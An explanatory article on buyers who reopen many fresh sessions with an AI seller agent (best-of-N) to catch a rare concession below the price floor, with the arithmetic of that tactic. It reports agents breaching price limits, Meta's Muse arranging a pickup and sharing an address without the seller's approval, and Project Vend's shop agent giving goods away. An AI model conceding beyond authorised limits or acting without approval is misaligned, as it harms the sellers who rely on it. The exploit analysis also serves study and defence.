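# Opening many negotiation sessions with an AI agent and keeping the best offer

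## AI agents that bargain, and the buyer who can start again

A seller agent is a program that bargains for a seller. It writes its messages using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the seller gives it instructions about price and terms. The buyer may be a person typing into a chat window or a second agent working for that person.

A seller agent may refuse a discount on a bicycle in one conversation and offer a generous one in another, even when the buyer makes the same request, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. A buyer can therefore hold many separate conversations with the same agent and return to the one with the best offer. The tactic's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller depend on a few quantities that are easy to define but harder to measure.

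### The agent's instructions

Before any customer arrives, the seller writes standing instructions for the agent, called a system prompt. For a single item, the prompt might give the list price, the extras the agent may offer (such as free delivery or a longer warranty) and the floor, which is the lowest price the agent may accept. The buyer normally sees only the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives an example of how such instructions are written. In December 2025 the company had its Claude model interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about the belongings they wanted to sell, the prices they hoped for and the style of haggling they preferred. The answers went into a system prompt for each person's agent, and the agents then traded on the office's Slack channels. On the one trading floor whose deals counted (three others ran alongside it for research), they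 closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody stepped in during the trading or approved the deals beforehand, though Anthropic said it does not think agents should work without such approval in the real world.

An AI agent may nearly always keep to a price floor in its system prompt, but the prompt alone can't guarantee this, because the model processes the floor as text along with everything the buyer writes. Some builders therefore add limits in ordinary program code. NegotiateAI, a fresh-produce marketplace featured in MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), gives each product hard-coded guardrails as well as a company-written prompt, and a human supervisor makes the final decision on every deal.

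AI agents sometimes overstep when they bargain. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of agents bargaining with each other, in which one buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A car dealership has since had the same problem with real money. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used X3 that the dealer valued at closer to $20,000. The dealer said the chatbot had mistaken the customer's loan balance for the price it should offer. The dealer first disowned the offer, then honoured it after CBC News got in touch. Both agents were buying and went too high, so a seller's agent that fails in the same way would go too low.

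A concession is any move by the agent towards the buyer's terms, whether authorised or not. A breach is a concession beyond what the seller authorised, such as a price below the floor. If the floor is $900, coming down from $1,000 to $940 is a concession but not a breach, because the seller deployed the agent to bargain in this way, while accepting $850 is a breach. The breach rate, p, is the probability that a single session ends in a breach.

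### Starting again

A session is one negotiation in which the agent has no memory of earlier ones. Agents work this way by default because a language model computes each reply from the system prompt and the conversation so far, and talking to a customer does not change the model. When a conversation ends, its text is no longer used, and the next one starts with only the system prompt. A seller can add memory by storing transcripts and feeding them back to the model when the same customer returns, but this takes extra software and works only if that software recognises the customer.

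The buyer's procedure is then short.

1. The buyer settles on the item and on what counts as a better result, usually a lower price.
2. The buyer opens N sessions with the same seller agent, all at once or one after another, each time as if arriving for the first time.
3. In each session the buyer bargains until the agent makes a final offer or refuses to move, and does not yet accept.
4. The buyer compares the N final offers.
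5. The buyer accepts the best one and abandons the rest.

This is best-of-N, which means making N attempts and keeping only the most favourable result. It takes no bargaining talent, since the buyer can send much the same messages every time and rely on the agent's responses to vary. If the agent refuses, the buyer loses only the time and computing used in that session. An agent that holds firm in 99 sessions still fails to protect its seller if it concedes too much in the hundredth and the buyer accepts that offer.

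For a person, opening a hundred chats would be a miserable way to spend a weekend. For software it is a loop. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, call this "cheap replication": a buyer's system can hand one purchasing task to many copies of a negotiating agent, and each extra copy costs only some computing, some time and some of the seller's attention. NegotiateAI gives a sense of the speeds involved. MIT IDE puts the whole run, from matching a buyer with a seller to sending a deal up for approval, at 22 seconds. At that pace a hundred negotiations in a row would take about 37 minutes, and a hundred at once would take no longer than one. (The multiplication is only an illustration. NegotiateAI matches different companies with each other and was not built for reopening talks with one.)

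Software can also keep repeating a tedious task. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* describes a test by The Verge in which Meta's agent Muse spent hours renewing 20-minute reservations on ten luxury items at the resale site The RealReal, without buying any. The test involved no bargaining, but a buyer who keeps reopening sessions needs the same persistence.

The buyer can keep the best offer only if it stays open while the other sessions finish. If the agent treats agreement on a price as a sale, a buyer who runs sessions side by side may buy the item several times. Xu and Zhu therefore assign a penalty to every agreement beyond the first, which covers the work of cancelling, the harm to sellers and the damage to the buyer's reputation. If offers lapse quickly, the buyer can instead go through the sessions one at a time and stop at the first price that is good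 enough.

### The same trick by telephone

People were doing this with call centres long before AI agents existed. Frequent flyers call it HUCA, for "hang up, call again". In View from the Wing's *Hang Up, Call Back*, the travel writer Gary Leff advises callers who dislike an airline employee's answer to end the call politely and ring again, because employees differ in competence and willingness to help. He suggests that novices collect three refusals before believing that the answer is no. In another post on View from the Wing, Leff describes ringing US Airways four times to ask to move one leg of an award ticket into business class. The first and third employees said it was impossible without cancelling the ticket, the second wanted $150, and the fourth said "Sure, no problem."

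Some of what callers get this way is what the airline owed them. Leff acknowledges that some of it is not, and lists extra stopovers, waived fees and upgrades that the rules probably did not allow. These are breaches in the sense defined above, and the callers got them by calling repeatedly.

The telephone version also takes time on hold, and it can fail when employees leave notes. Leff admits that after waiting 20 minutes, it is tempting to stay on the line and argue, which rarely works. Leff also finds that once an employee has written in the booking that the customer has already been refused, colleagues rarely contradict it. In *How do you fix your most common travel problems?*, Elliott (2019) describes a traveller who got an award ticket from a second employee after the first had refused, but warns that big companies now attach call records to reservations, so the method works best on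 smaller firms. In *a simple tip*, FlyerTalk forum member CPRich (2015) says a repeat caller may hear, "I see you just called on this topic 5 minutes ago".

These are anecdotes, and nobody in them counted how often calling back succeeds. Calling back is still a good precedent for opening many sessions with an AI agent. Time on hold corresponds to what the buyer spends on each session, and the note in the booking corresponds to a memory that the seller adds. The comparison is weakest on why the answers vary. A caller who rings back reaches a different employee, but a buyer who opens a new session reaches the same model with the same instructions, so any difference in the answer has to come from something else.

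### Three tactics that look similar

A buyer can also stay in a single session and keep arguing. BMW Toronto's customer got the excessive offer in one text exchange, with no restart. Persistence may well work, but each refusal and each price the buyer has proposed stays in the text from which the model computes its next reply. A buyer who has said "I could do $950" cannot take it back. Opening a new session removes that text, but the buyer also loses any concessions already won. A buyer can combine the two methods by arguing for, say, twenty turns in each of fifty sessions.

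Xu and Zhu analyse the older and more respectable practice of asking many sellers for quotes. In their model, a purchasing platform approaches several sellers at once, each with its own minimum price, and has no time for a second round. Any low price a seller accepts is therefore at or above that seller's minimum. Reopening sessions with one seller is different because the minimum is the same in every session. If the agent agrees to a price below it, the agent has made a mistake that reveals nothing about the seller's costs, and the seller bears the loss. The number of sellers in a market also limits how many quotes a buyer can collect, while one agent will keep starting new sessions for as long as its operator allows. Some of the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to both cases, which makes Xu and Zhu's paper useful well beyond its own subject, although its results come from theory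 and simulation rather than live negotiations.

The third related method is training. An engineer can improve a negotiating model by reinforcement learning, which means letting it bargain many times and adjusting it towards whatever earned more. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies this method to a seller who can exchange only a limited number of messages with a pool of buyers and must therefore work out which of them values the item most. An engineer could train a buyer in the same way to find the weaknesses of a particular seller agent. This would raise the chance of success in each session, but it would take data, computing and some skill. Best-of-N leaves that chance unchanged and relies on opening more sessions, so the buyer need not learn anything from one session to the next.

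### Where agents negotiate today

As of late 2026, most haggling between AI agents still takes place in experiments. In September, Anthropic published *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to its office market. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The produce marketplace NegotiateAI is based on 182,812 simulated negotiations, and its next step is a controlled pilot with live suppliers and buyers.

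Companies are preparing for agents to do more bargaining. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, Anthropic is asking law firms how an agent should balance a client's interest against a fair outcome, and AI companies are considering agents that would haggle over prices, service disputes and even pay. Forecasters working with Mastercard expect agents to negotiate at scale for shoppers by 2030, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*. One of them, Magnus Lindkvist, thinks business-to-business trade has the most to gain, but so far he sees only "a mild interest" among companies.

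Sellers' agents already answer real customers, as BMW Toronto's chatbot did. On Facebook Marketplace, a Toronto man selling a keyboard had switched on a setting that let Meta's Muse reply to messages. Muse arranged a pickup without his knowledge, as EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports, and gave the buyer the address, according to Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*. The seller had expected Muse to ask for approval before any visit. Buyers' agents are less consistently accepted. Some retailers allow them, while Amazon blocks them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports, and eBay has begun to restrict some of them, according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*.

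### An invented example

None of these cases includes a breach rate, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a seller lists an item at $1,000 and gives its agent a floor of $900. In 99% of sessions, the agent keeps to the floor, and its final offer is equally likely to be any price between $900 and $1,000. In the other 1%, it offers the item at $700, which is $200 below the floor. The breach rate p is therefore 0.01.

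Every figure in the example is invented, and nobody has measured an agent that behaves like this. For simplicity, the example assumes that every session ends in an offer, that all breaches produce the same price, and that no session influences another. It also covers only one scenario, a fixed combination of agent, item and buyer approach, whereas a real seller would face many scenarios with different breach rates.

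A buyer who opens one session and accepts the offer will pay $947.50 on average, given a 99% chance of paying $950 and a 1% chance of paying $700. To a seller who looks only at that average, the agent seems to be working well, because the average is nearly $50 above the floor and 99 customers in 100 pay an authorised price.

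## Why the same agent offers different terms in different sessions

In the invented example, the seller agent concedes in one session out of a hundred, for an unspecified reason. Even with the same model, instructions and item, sessions can differ in the random choice of words, the workload of the computers that run the model, the buyer's own text, and the direction the conversation takes after its first few messages.

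### Drawing words at random

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text.

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by d, the odds on the higher-scoring one are e^(d/T) to 1. Suppose an agent has written "The lowest I can go is $" and the model scores "900" four points above "850". (The scores are invented.) At a temperature of 1, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the agent names the lower price about 1.8% of the time. At a temperature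 of 2 it does so about 12% of the time, and at 0.5 about 0.03%.

An instruction such as "never go below $900" should make the model less likely to choose the token "850", but some probability remains, however small, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before randomly selecting one, as some settings do.

Many sellers will probably leave the temperature at its default. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran thousands of negotiations between agents at a temperature of 1.0, because that is the default when a developer's program calls a model and is common in deployed products.

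A reply of 150 tokens takes 150 random draws, most of which choose between interchangeable words such as "happy" and "glad". A few determine whether the agent refuses or apologizes and offers a discount. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they reply, usually hidden from the customer, and those tokens are drawn at random too. The model may conclude in one session that the price floor is firm and in another that a patient customer deserves an exception.

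### What still varies at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same text may not produce the same reply every time. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A large model needs billions of operations for each token and usually works with fewer digits, which makes the rounding coarser.

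A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches. The software may group the additions differently for a batch of four requests than for a batch of forty, so the last digits of each token's score depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This affects the reply only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. The rounding can then reverse their order, and the rest of the conversation builds on a different word. Engineers can make the software add in the same order for every batch size, but it then runs somewhat slower.

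Rounding is therefore likely to be a much weaker source of variation than random drawing. It could not close a four-point gap like the one between "900" and "850". But setting the temperature to zero still does not guarantee that a seller's agent will give identical answers to identical messages, and buyers can also vary their messages.

### The buyer's wording

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated part of the effect of wording. In the study, 13 models bargained over a single price, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller, against a simulated opponent. A program chose the opponent's prices and decided which offers to accept, and a language model only put those decisions into words. The wording gave genuine clues to the opponent's attitude in only some versions.

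All 13 models did worse with the clues, which should have helped them. The loss ranged from about 1% to 6% of the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. Zhang and colleagues argue that warm messages led the models to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure made their behaviour brittle. The loss shrank for all 11 models that they retested with real price histories from Amazon, perhaps because a known market price gave the models a firmer reference point.

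A buyer's manner can matter more than this. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of a negotiation and gave the two agents personalities. It scored each deal out of 100, with high marks for quick agreements near the midpoint between the two sides' limits. Deals with an aggressive seller scored 92.7 when the buyer was budget-conscious, 78.8 when the buyer was an experienced bargain hunter and 44.1 when the buyer was a busy professional, who seems to have conceded too early.

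The terms also depend on the buyer's stated budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that buyer agents with low budgets won larger discounts than those with high budgets. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Part of that gap exists because a buyer who cannot afford the list price can only close a deal at a discount. But the paper also found that agents with high budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible.

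These experiments show that the buyer's side of the conversation affects the price. But they changed much more than the greeting, so they don't show how much a buyer gains by writing "Hi there" instead of "Hello".

### Repeating an opening and rewriting it

If a buyer pastes the same opening message into every session, the scenario stays the same, and the agent's first reply can differ only because of random sampling and rounding. Rewording the opening may change the scenario, and with it the breach rate. In best-of-N attacks on chatbots' safety rules, varied wording works better than identical repetition. Later messages are hard to keep identical because the buyer normally has to answer what the agent wrote, unless they send a fixed script regardless of the replies.

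By the law of total variance, the variance of the final price (its standard deviation squared) equals the average variance among sessions with the same opening plus the variance of the average prices for different openings.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that prices have a standard deviation of $10 among sessions with the same opening, and that the average prices for different openings have a standard deviation of $20. Across all openings, the variance is then 100 + 400 = 500, a standard deviation of about $22. A buyer who repeats one opening gets only the $10 spread, around an average that may be good or bad.

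Most bargaining experiments cannot separate the seller agent's own randomness from its response to different wording, because a language model also plays the buyer. The buyer agent gets the same instructions in each run but writes a new opening each time, so either could explain a different offer.

### Early moves

A small difference at the start of a conversation can grow, because later messages build on it. In one run of Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, the seller's agent asked about $75 for a worn folding bicycle. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they closed at $65. If the buyer's agent had happened to open at $45 and the seller's agent had still proposed splitting the difference, the price would have been $60.

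Revealing a budget early can hurt a buyer more than opening with a low bid. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did as soon as the seller agent asked. The seller agents then based their offers on those budgets, even when they were above the list price, and the buyer agents accepted.

*LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that seller agents running on three of the four models tested also often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the conversation, against their instructions. Such a session helps a buyer who restarts, even if it ends without a deal, because the buyer enters the next one knowing the seller's lowest price.

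Over a longer run, small differences can decide whether the same model's business survives. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, had 18 models each run a simulated online business five times, for a simulated year each time. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, and only the phrasing of the suppliers' messages varied between runs. Four models went bankrupt in some runs but not in others. The models were buying stock from suppliers and managing stores, so the result does not give a breach rate for a seller agent.

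Fan and colleagues deliberately kept the suppliers' behaviour fixed. They argue that suppliers run by a language model add "substantial sampling noise" and make results hard to reproduce. A buyer who keeps reopening sessions is trying to profit from that noise.

### The same goods in four markets

Project Deal resembles a test of restarting, because Anthropic ran the whole market four times at once. The same 69 people took part in each run, with the same belongings and the same instructions to their agents. In Runs A and D, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic ran each set-up twice to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference between the set-ups.

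The four markets produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold at least twice. If no item sold twice in the same market, those 161 items account for at most 644 deals, so at least 138 other items sold in only one of the four markets. Whether a seller's agent closed a deal evidently varied considerably from run to run, though some of that variation comes from the change of model in Runs B and C.

In the experiment's best-known price comparison, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one market and Opus sold it for $65 in another. The seller and the buyer were the same people both times. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Because the model doing the selling changed in both cases, neither pair of prices measures one model's randomness.

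In Anthropic's data, the model itself changed the price by a few dollars on average. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. An estimate from all 782 deals, adjusted for the buyer's model, gives Opus sellers an advantage of $2.68. The bicycle's $27 gap is many times larger than either figure. Luck may account for some of it, but one pair of sales is too few to tell how much.

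A better comparison would measure how far the price moved for each item that sold in both Run A and Run D, where Opus represented everybody. Anthropic's article on the experiment does not report this. Even that comparison would overstate the randomness of a single seller agent. Agents acted in random order in the Slack channel, so different buyers could reach an item first, and an agent that had already spent much of its $100 budget on other items had less to offer.

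### A hundred negotiations over one house

Shah and colleagues studied something closer to repeated sessions. They used a bargaining exercise about a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller must get at least $225,000, and the buyer can pay at most $235,000. For each of four OpenAI models, they had two copies play buyer and seller 100 times. They then compared the results with those of people who had done the same exercise.

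Shah and colleagues measure spread by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the results. Depending on the model, it was roughly $1,400 to $2,000 when the agents negotiated in ordinary language and roughly $1,600 to $2,100 when they could exchange only numbers. These figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues list slightly different ranges for buyers and sellers, even though each deal has only one price. Prices were no more consistent without conversation, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the offers themselves and not from how persuasively the agents present them.

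A band of $2,000 is less than 1% of the price of the house, but about a fifth of the $10,000 that the two sides were bargaining over. The second comparison matters more to a seller agent with limited room to negotiate. The people in the exercise had a somewhat narrower band of about $1,000 to $1,700 when they negotiated in ordinary language.

With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the median deal was $225,000, the seller's floor, so at least half the deals closed at or below that price. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the seller's and buyer's limits.

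The median price depended on the text the agents received. In further tests, Shah and colleagues varied how patient each side was and how good its alternatives were, and ran each version with and without a description of the house and comparable homes. In two of the six versions, removing the description lowered o4-mini's median price from $235,000 to $225,000, the whole bargaining range. An outside buyer cannot change both agents' instructions, as the researchers did, but can add or withhold details in conversation.

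The experiment is a limited guide to what a buyer could gain by restarting a negotiation. Both agents varied, so the spread reflects the buyer's randomness as well as the seller's. All four models were small and dated from 2024 and 2025. The interquartile range also leaves out the cheapest quarter of the deals, which are the ones a buyer with many sessions cares about.

### How often agents go beyond their limits

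Four of these studies counted how often agents broke a limit on price or profit, although each drew the line in a different place.

| Study | What counted | Runs of each case | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Seller agrees to a price below wholesale cost | One | 0.31% (o4-mini) | 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Liang and Xu | Either side accepts a contract that loses it money | 15, at temperature 1.0 | 0.0% (three flagship models) | 19.2% (three baseline models) |
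| Zhang and colleagues | Agent breaks its own price limit or the price bounds, or makes an invalid move | One, at temperature 0 | 0% (seven of 13 models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Liu and colleagues | Agents propose a price outside the permitted range | One, at temperature 0 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2) | 10.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

All of these rates come from simulated negotiations, and none of them measures p. Zhu and colleagues paired nine models with one another over 50 products and five budgets, for 2,250 negotiations per seller model, but they ran each combination of seller, buyer, product and budget only once. A rate of 2% could therefore mean that the agent has a 2% chance of selling below cost in every scenario, or that it always does so in one scenario out of fifty and never in the rest. Reopening sessions in the same scenario would improve a buyer's chance of a below-cost sale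 only in the first case.

Liang and Xu repeated each scenario 15 times. A seller agent with a production cost of 30 per unit negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer agent, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The core experiment covered nine models and 16 versions of the task, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The most capable models never accepted a losing contract, while the middle tier did so in 0.6% of cases and the older or smaller baseline models in 19.2%.

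Fifteen repetitions are still too few to catch a rare breach. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaching in each session, 15 sessions would reveal it only about 14% of the time. Pooling the versions helps. The core experiment gave each tier 720 negotiations, and a count of zero in 720 is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. For the seven models with no violations in 1,800 of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, the corresponding limit is about 0.17%. (Both limits treat every negotiation as equally risky, which it probably isn't.)

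The 19.2% figure also needs care because it covers buyers as well as sellers, and a buyer has to work out expected sales under uncertain demand before it can tell whether a contract is profitable. Some of these agents may have miscalculated rather than conceded too much on price. Liang and Xu also found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the unit price instead of the total payment. They corrected those entries before computing their results, but a shop's checkout system might have charged the lower amount.

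Agents seem to breach their price limits more often when the buyer cannot afford an authorised price. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyer agents a budget 20% below the seller's cost, so that the only correct outcome was no deal. Most seller agents sold below cost more often in that situation than in any other. Qwen2.5-7B did so almost 18.5% of the time, and o4-mini sold below cost only in that situation. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GLM-5.1 bargained well when a deal was possible but offered prices beyond its own limit when none was. Hardly any such offers led to a sale, because the simulated opponent kept to its own limit. Only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal when no price suited both sides, and it did so once in 600 attempts.

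A buyer who keeps starting new sessions can choose how to approach the agent, and claiming to have little money looks promising. An average over all kinds of buyers will understate how often that approach works.

More capable models usually keep to their limits better, but not always. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GLM-5.1 won the largest share of the surplus in the deals it closed, yet it committed violations in 1.33% of its negotiations. GPT-4o-mini was by far the weakest bargainer but committed none, partly because it failed to reach a deal in almost half of the cases where one was possible, which gave it fewer chances to agree to something bad. The same model is in Liang and Xu's baseline tier, which had a 19.2% violation rate. A model's violation rate in one test is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, let alone in a real shop.

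### Agents in real shops

Deployed agents do make concessions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a Claude agent called Claudius. In the first phase, employees talked the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for its stock, and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as its boss.

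Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The boss refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

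Anthropic later gave an installation to reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let them attack it. They found several ways to get goods, including a PlayStation 5, for nothing.

These cases show that p is above zero for some agents in real use, but we can't estimate its value from them. The customers were colleagues who kept coming back and could build on whatever had worked before. In the second phase, the shop also kept customer records, so the agent had some memory of earlier requests. Those records could make the agent more careful with a persistent customer or lead it to treat an old discount as a precedent. The fall in discounts is also hard to interpret, since Anthropic notes that the staff had begun to tire of asking. Without a count of the requests, we can't calculate how often a single request succeeded.

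### An early car sale

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) describes a public event in central Europe where ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, tried to sell participants a used car worth between $10,000 and $50,000. It had the same instructions and opened at $45,000 every time, but the final prices in 41 negotiations averaged about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a tenth of the participants got the car for less than $10,000, and one got it for nothing.

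The study is now of historical interest, because its model is long out of date and was instructed to "negotiate hard" without being given a floor. Most of the spread probably comes from the participants, who ranged from people who typed a number and waited to one who told ChatGPT it was now a kind-hearted pirate. Schneider and colleagues did see randomness from the model itself while preparing the game. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT often, but not always, started playing both sides of the negotiation, and they had to dictate its first message to prevent this.

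### The missing experiment

None of these experiments opened many fresh sessions with one seller agent, kept the buyer's words the same and recorded the lowest price. Shah and colleagues repeated one negotiation often enough to show a spread of results, but they let the buyer vary. Liang and Xu used a realistic temperature and repeated each condition, but a model played the buyer. Zhang and colleagues controlled the opponent but set the temperature to zero and ran each case once.

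The experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would fix the model, the system prompt, the item and the floor, set the temperature to what sellers use in practice, then run one scripted buyer through about 2,000 fresh sessions and record every final offer. If the true rate of floor breaches were 1%, about 20 sessions would end in one; if it were 0.1%, about two would. A second batch, with 100 different openings and 20 sessions for each, would show how much rewording the opening adds to the variation. The researcher should publish every price, because an average or an interquartile range would hide the few low offers the buyer is looking for.

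## What a buyer gains by keeping the best of N sessions

Until someone runs that experiment, we won't know what a hundred sessions with a real seller agent are worth. But if we assume a breach rate and a spread of prices, we can calculate the chance that at least one session ends in a breach and the price the buyer can expect to pay.

### The chance of at least one breach

If a session ends in a breach with probability p, it ends without one with probability 1 − p. When sessions don't affect one another, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all N sessions end without a breach is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one breach is what remains:

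1 − (1 − p)^N

In the invented example, p is 1%, so the chance of at least one success in ten sessions is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The chance reaches 50% at 69 sessions, 63% at 100 and 95% at 300.

A buyer who opens 100 sessions, each with a 1% chance of a breach, gets one breach on average but is not certain to get any. Of the buyers who do this, about 37% get no breach, 37% get exactly one and 26% get two or more. The extra breaches are useless to a buyer who wants a single item.

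When the breach rate p is small, a buyer needs about 0.69/p sessions for an even chance of a breach and about 3/p for a 95% chance, so halving the rate only doubles the number of sessions. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a paper on training seller agents, reinforcement learning cut the share of negotiations in which an agent broke a rule from 43.3% to 1.3%. The rules covered message formats and the matching of buyers to products as well as prices below cost, so these figures are not breach rates. If they were, the training would have raised the number of sessions needed for an even chance of a breach from two to 53. That increase would discourage a buyer negotiating by hand but give little protection against one using a program.

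Zhu and colleagues measured rates of below-cost sales ranging from 0.31% to 7.91%. If the rate were fixed across sessions, a buyer would need 224 sessions at the lowest rate, or nine at the highest, for an even chance of at least one below-cost sale. These counts are only illustrations, because the measured rates pool many scenarios.

Xu and Zhu use the same formula for a buyer who approaches many sellers at once. In their reference market, the best plan is to offer 13 sellers a price that each has a 16% chance of accepting, which gives the buyer about a 90% chance of a deal. A buyer who can approach only one seller should offer more, enough for a 54% chance. A buyer with more attempts can hold out for a better price in each one, and the same is true of repeated sessions with one agent.

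### The expected best price

A buyer gains from restarting even if no session ends in a breach, because some authorised offers are better than others. In the example, these offers are spread evenly between $900 and $1,000. Calculating the average value of the lowest of N such offers takes three steps.

1. The chance that one offer is more than x dollars above $900 is (100 − x)/100. For x = 20, it is 80%.
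2. The chance that all N offers are more than x dollars above $900 is that fraction multiplied by itself N times, or ((100 − x)/100)^N. With ten offers and x = 20, it is about 11%.
3. The average distance of the lowest offer above $900 is the area under this curve as x runs from 0 to 100. The area is 100/(N + 1).

The expected best price is therefore 900 + 100/(N + 1) dollars. This also follows without calculus, because N random points cut the range into N + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the lowest point is one gap above the bottom.

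One session gives $950, ten give $909.09 and a hundred give $900.99. The buyer gets most of the available discount early on.

*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) derives this result for shoppers who ask several sellers for a price. In the simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A shopper who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average, one who asks two pays $2.25 and one who asks three pays $2.125, so each further quote saves half as much as the one before. Stigler notes that the savings from each further quote shrink whatever the distribution of prices.

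### Results for the running example

To combine the two calculations, weight each outcome by its probability. If at least one session ends in a breach, the buyer pays $700. If none does, the buyer pays the best authorised price. The expected price is

(1 − 0.99^N) × 700 + 0.99^N × (900 + 100/(N + 1))

For ten sessions, the breach contributes 0.0956 × $700, or $66.93, and the authorised prices contribute 0.9044 × $909.09, or $822.17. The total is $889.10.

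| Sessions (N) | Chance of at least one breach | Expected best price without a breach | Expected best price overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $950.00 | $947.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $909.09 | $889 |
| 100 | 63.4% | $900.99 | $774 |
| 300 | 95.1% | $900.33 | $710 |

These figures, which follow from invented inputs, show how quickly the result can change.

Ordinary discounts come mostly from the early sessions, while later sessions save money mainly through breaches. Without breaches, ten sessions would lower the price from $950 to about $909, and another ninety would save only $8 more. With breaches, those ninety sessions save more than $115. A buyer who wants an ordinary discount can therefore stop early, but one who is hoping for a breach has a reason to continue.

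With 100 sessions, the buyer pays $700 about 63% of the time and close to $901 the rest of the time, for an average of $774. The seller either loses $200 against the floor or loses nothing, and can't learn much about the average from a single sale.

### Why the lower tail decides the result

If we rank every price the agent might offer from lowest to highest, the best of N offers falls on average 1/(N + 1) of the way up the ranking, for any continuous distribution of prices. With 100 sessions, that is about 1% of the way up. About 95% of the time, the best of 100 offers is in the lowest 3%.

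So the other 97% of the agent's behaviour has almost no effect on what this buyer pays. If the seller trained the agent to haggle harder in ordinary sessions, the average price would rise, but a buyer with 100 sessions would still pay almost the same.

Two invented agents illustrate the problem. Agent A's offers are spread evenly between $900 and $995, so it never goes below its floor and its average price is $947.50. Agent B is the agent in the running example, which has the same average price. A buyer who opens one session with each agent expects the same price from both, but a buyer who opens 100 sessions with each and keeps the best offer expects to pay about $901 to A's seller and $774 to B's.

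An agent with a higher average price can do worse for the seller when a buyer keeps the best of many offers. Suppose Agent C asks $960 in 99% of sessions and $700 in the other 1%. Its average is $957.40, almost $10 higher than A's, so a seller comparing averages would choose it. But the buyer's expected best offer from 100 sessions with C is about $795, $106 lower than with A.

Xu and Zhu model sellers whose minimum prices vary symmetrically around a fixed average, and find that a wider spread can help or hurt the buyer, depending on how the buyer searches. If the buyer's best plan is to name a price that each seller will probably refuse, a wider spread helps, since "parallel search makes the lower tail usable". If the buyer needs each seller to be more likely than not to accept, a wider spread hurts, because a reliable deal then costs more. Someone who keeps reopening sessions in the hope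 of a rare mistake is in the first situation.

### Three shapes of spread

A buyer gains more from many sessions when the agent's lowest prices fall further below its average. The next table gives the expected best price for three invented agents, each with an average price of $947.50.

| Spread of final offers | 1 session | 10 sessions | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from $900 to $995 | $947.50 | $909 | $901 | $900 |
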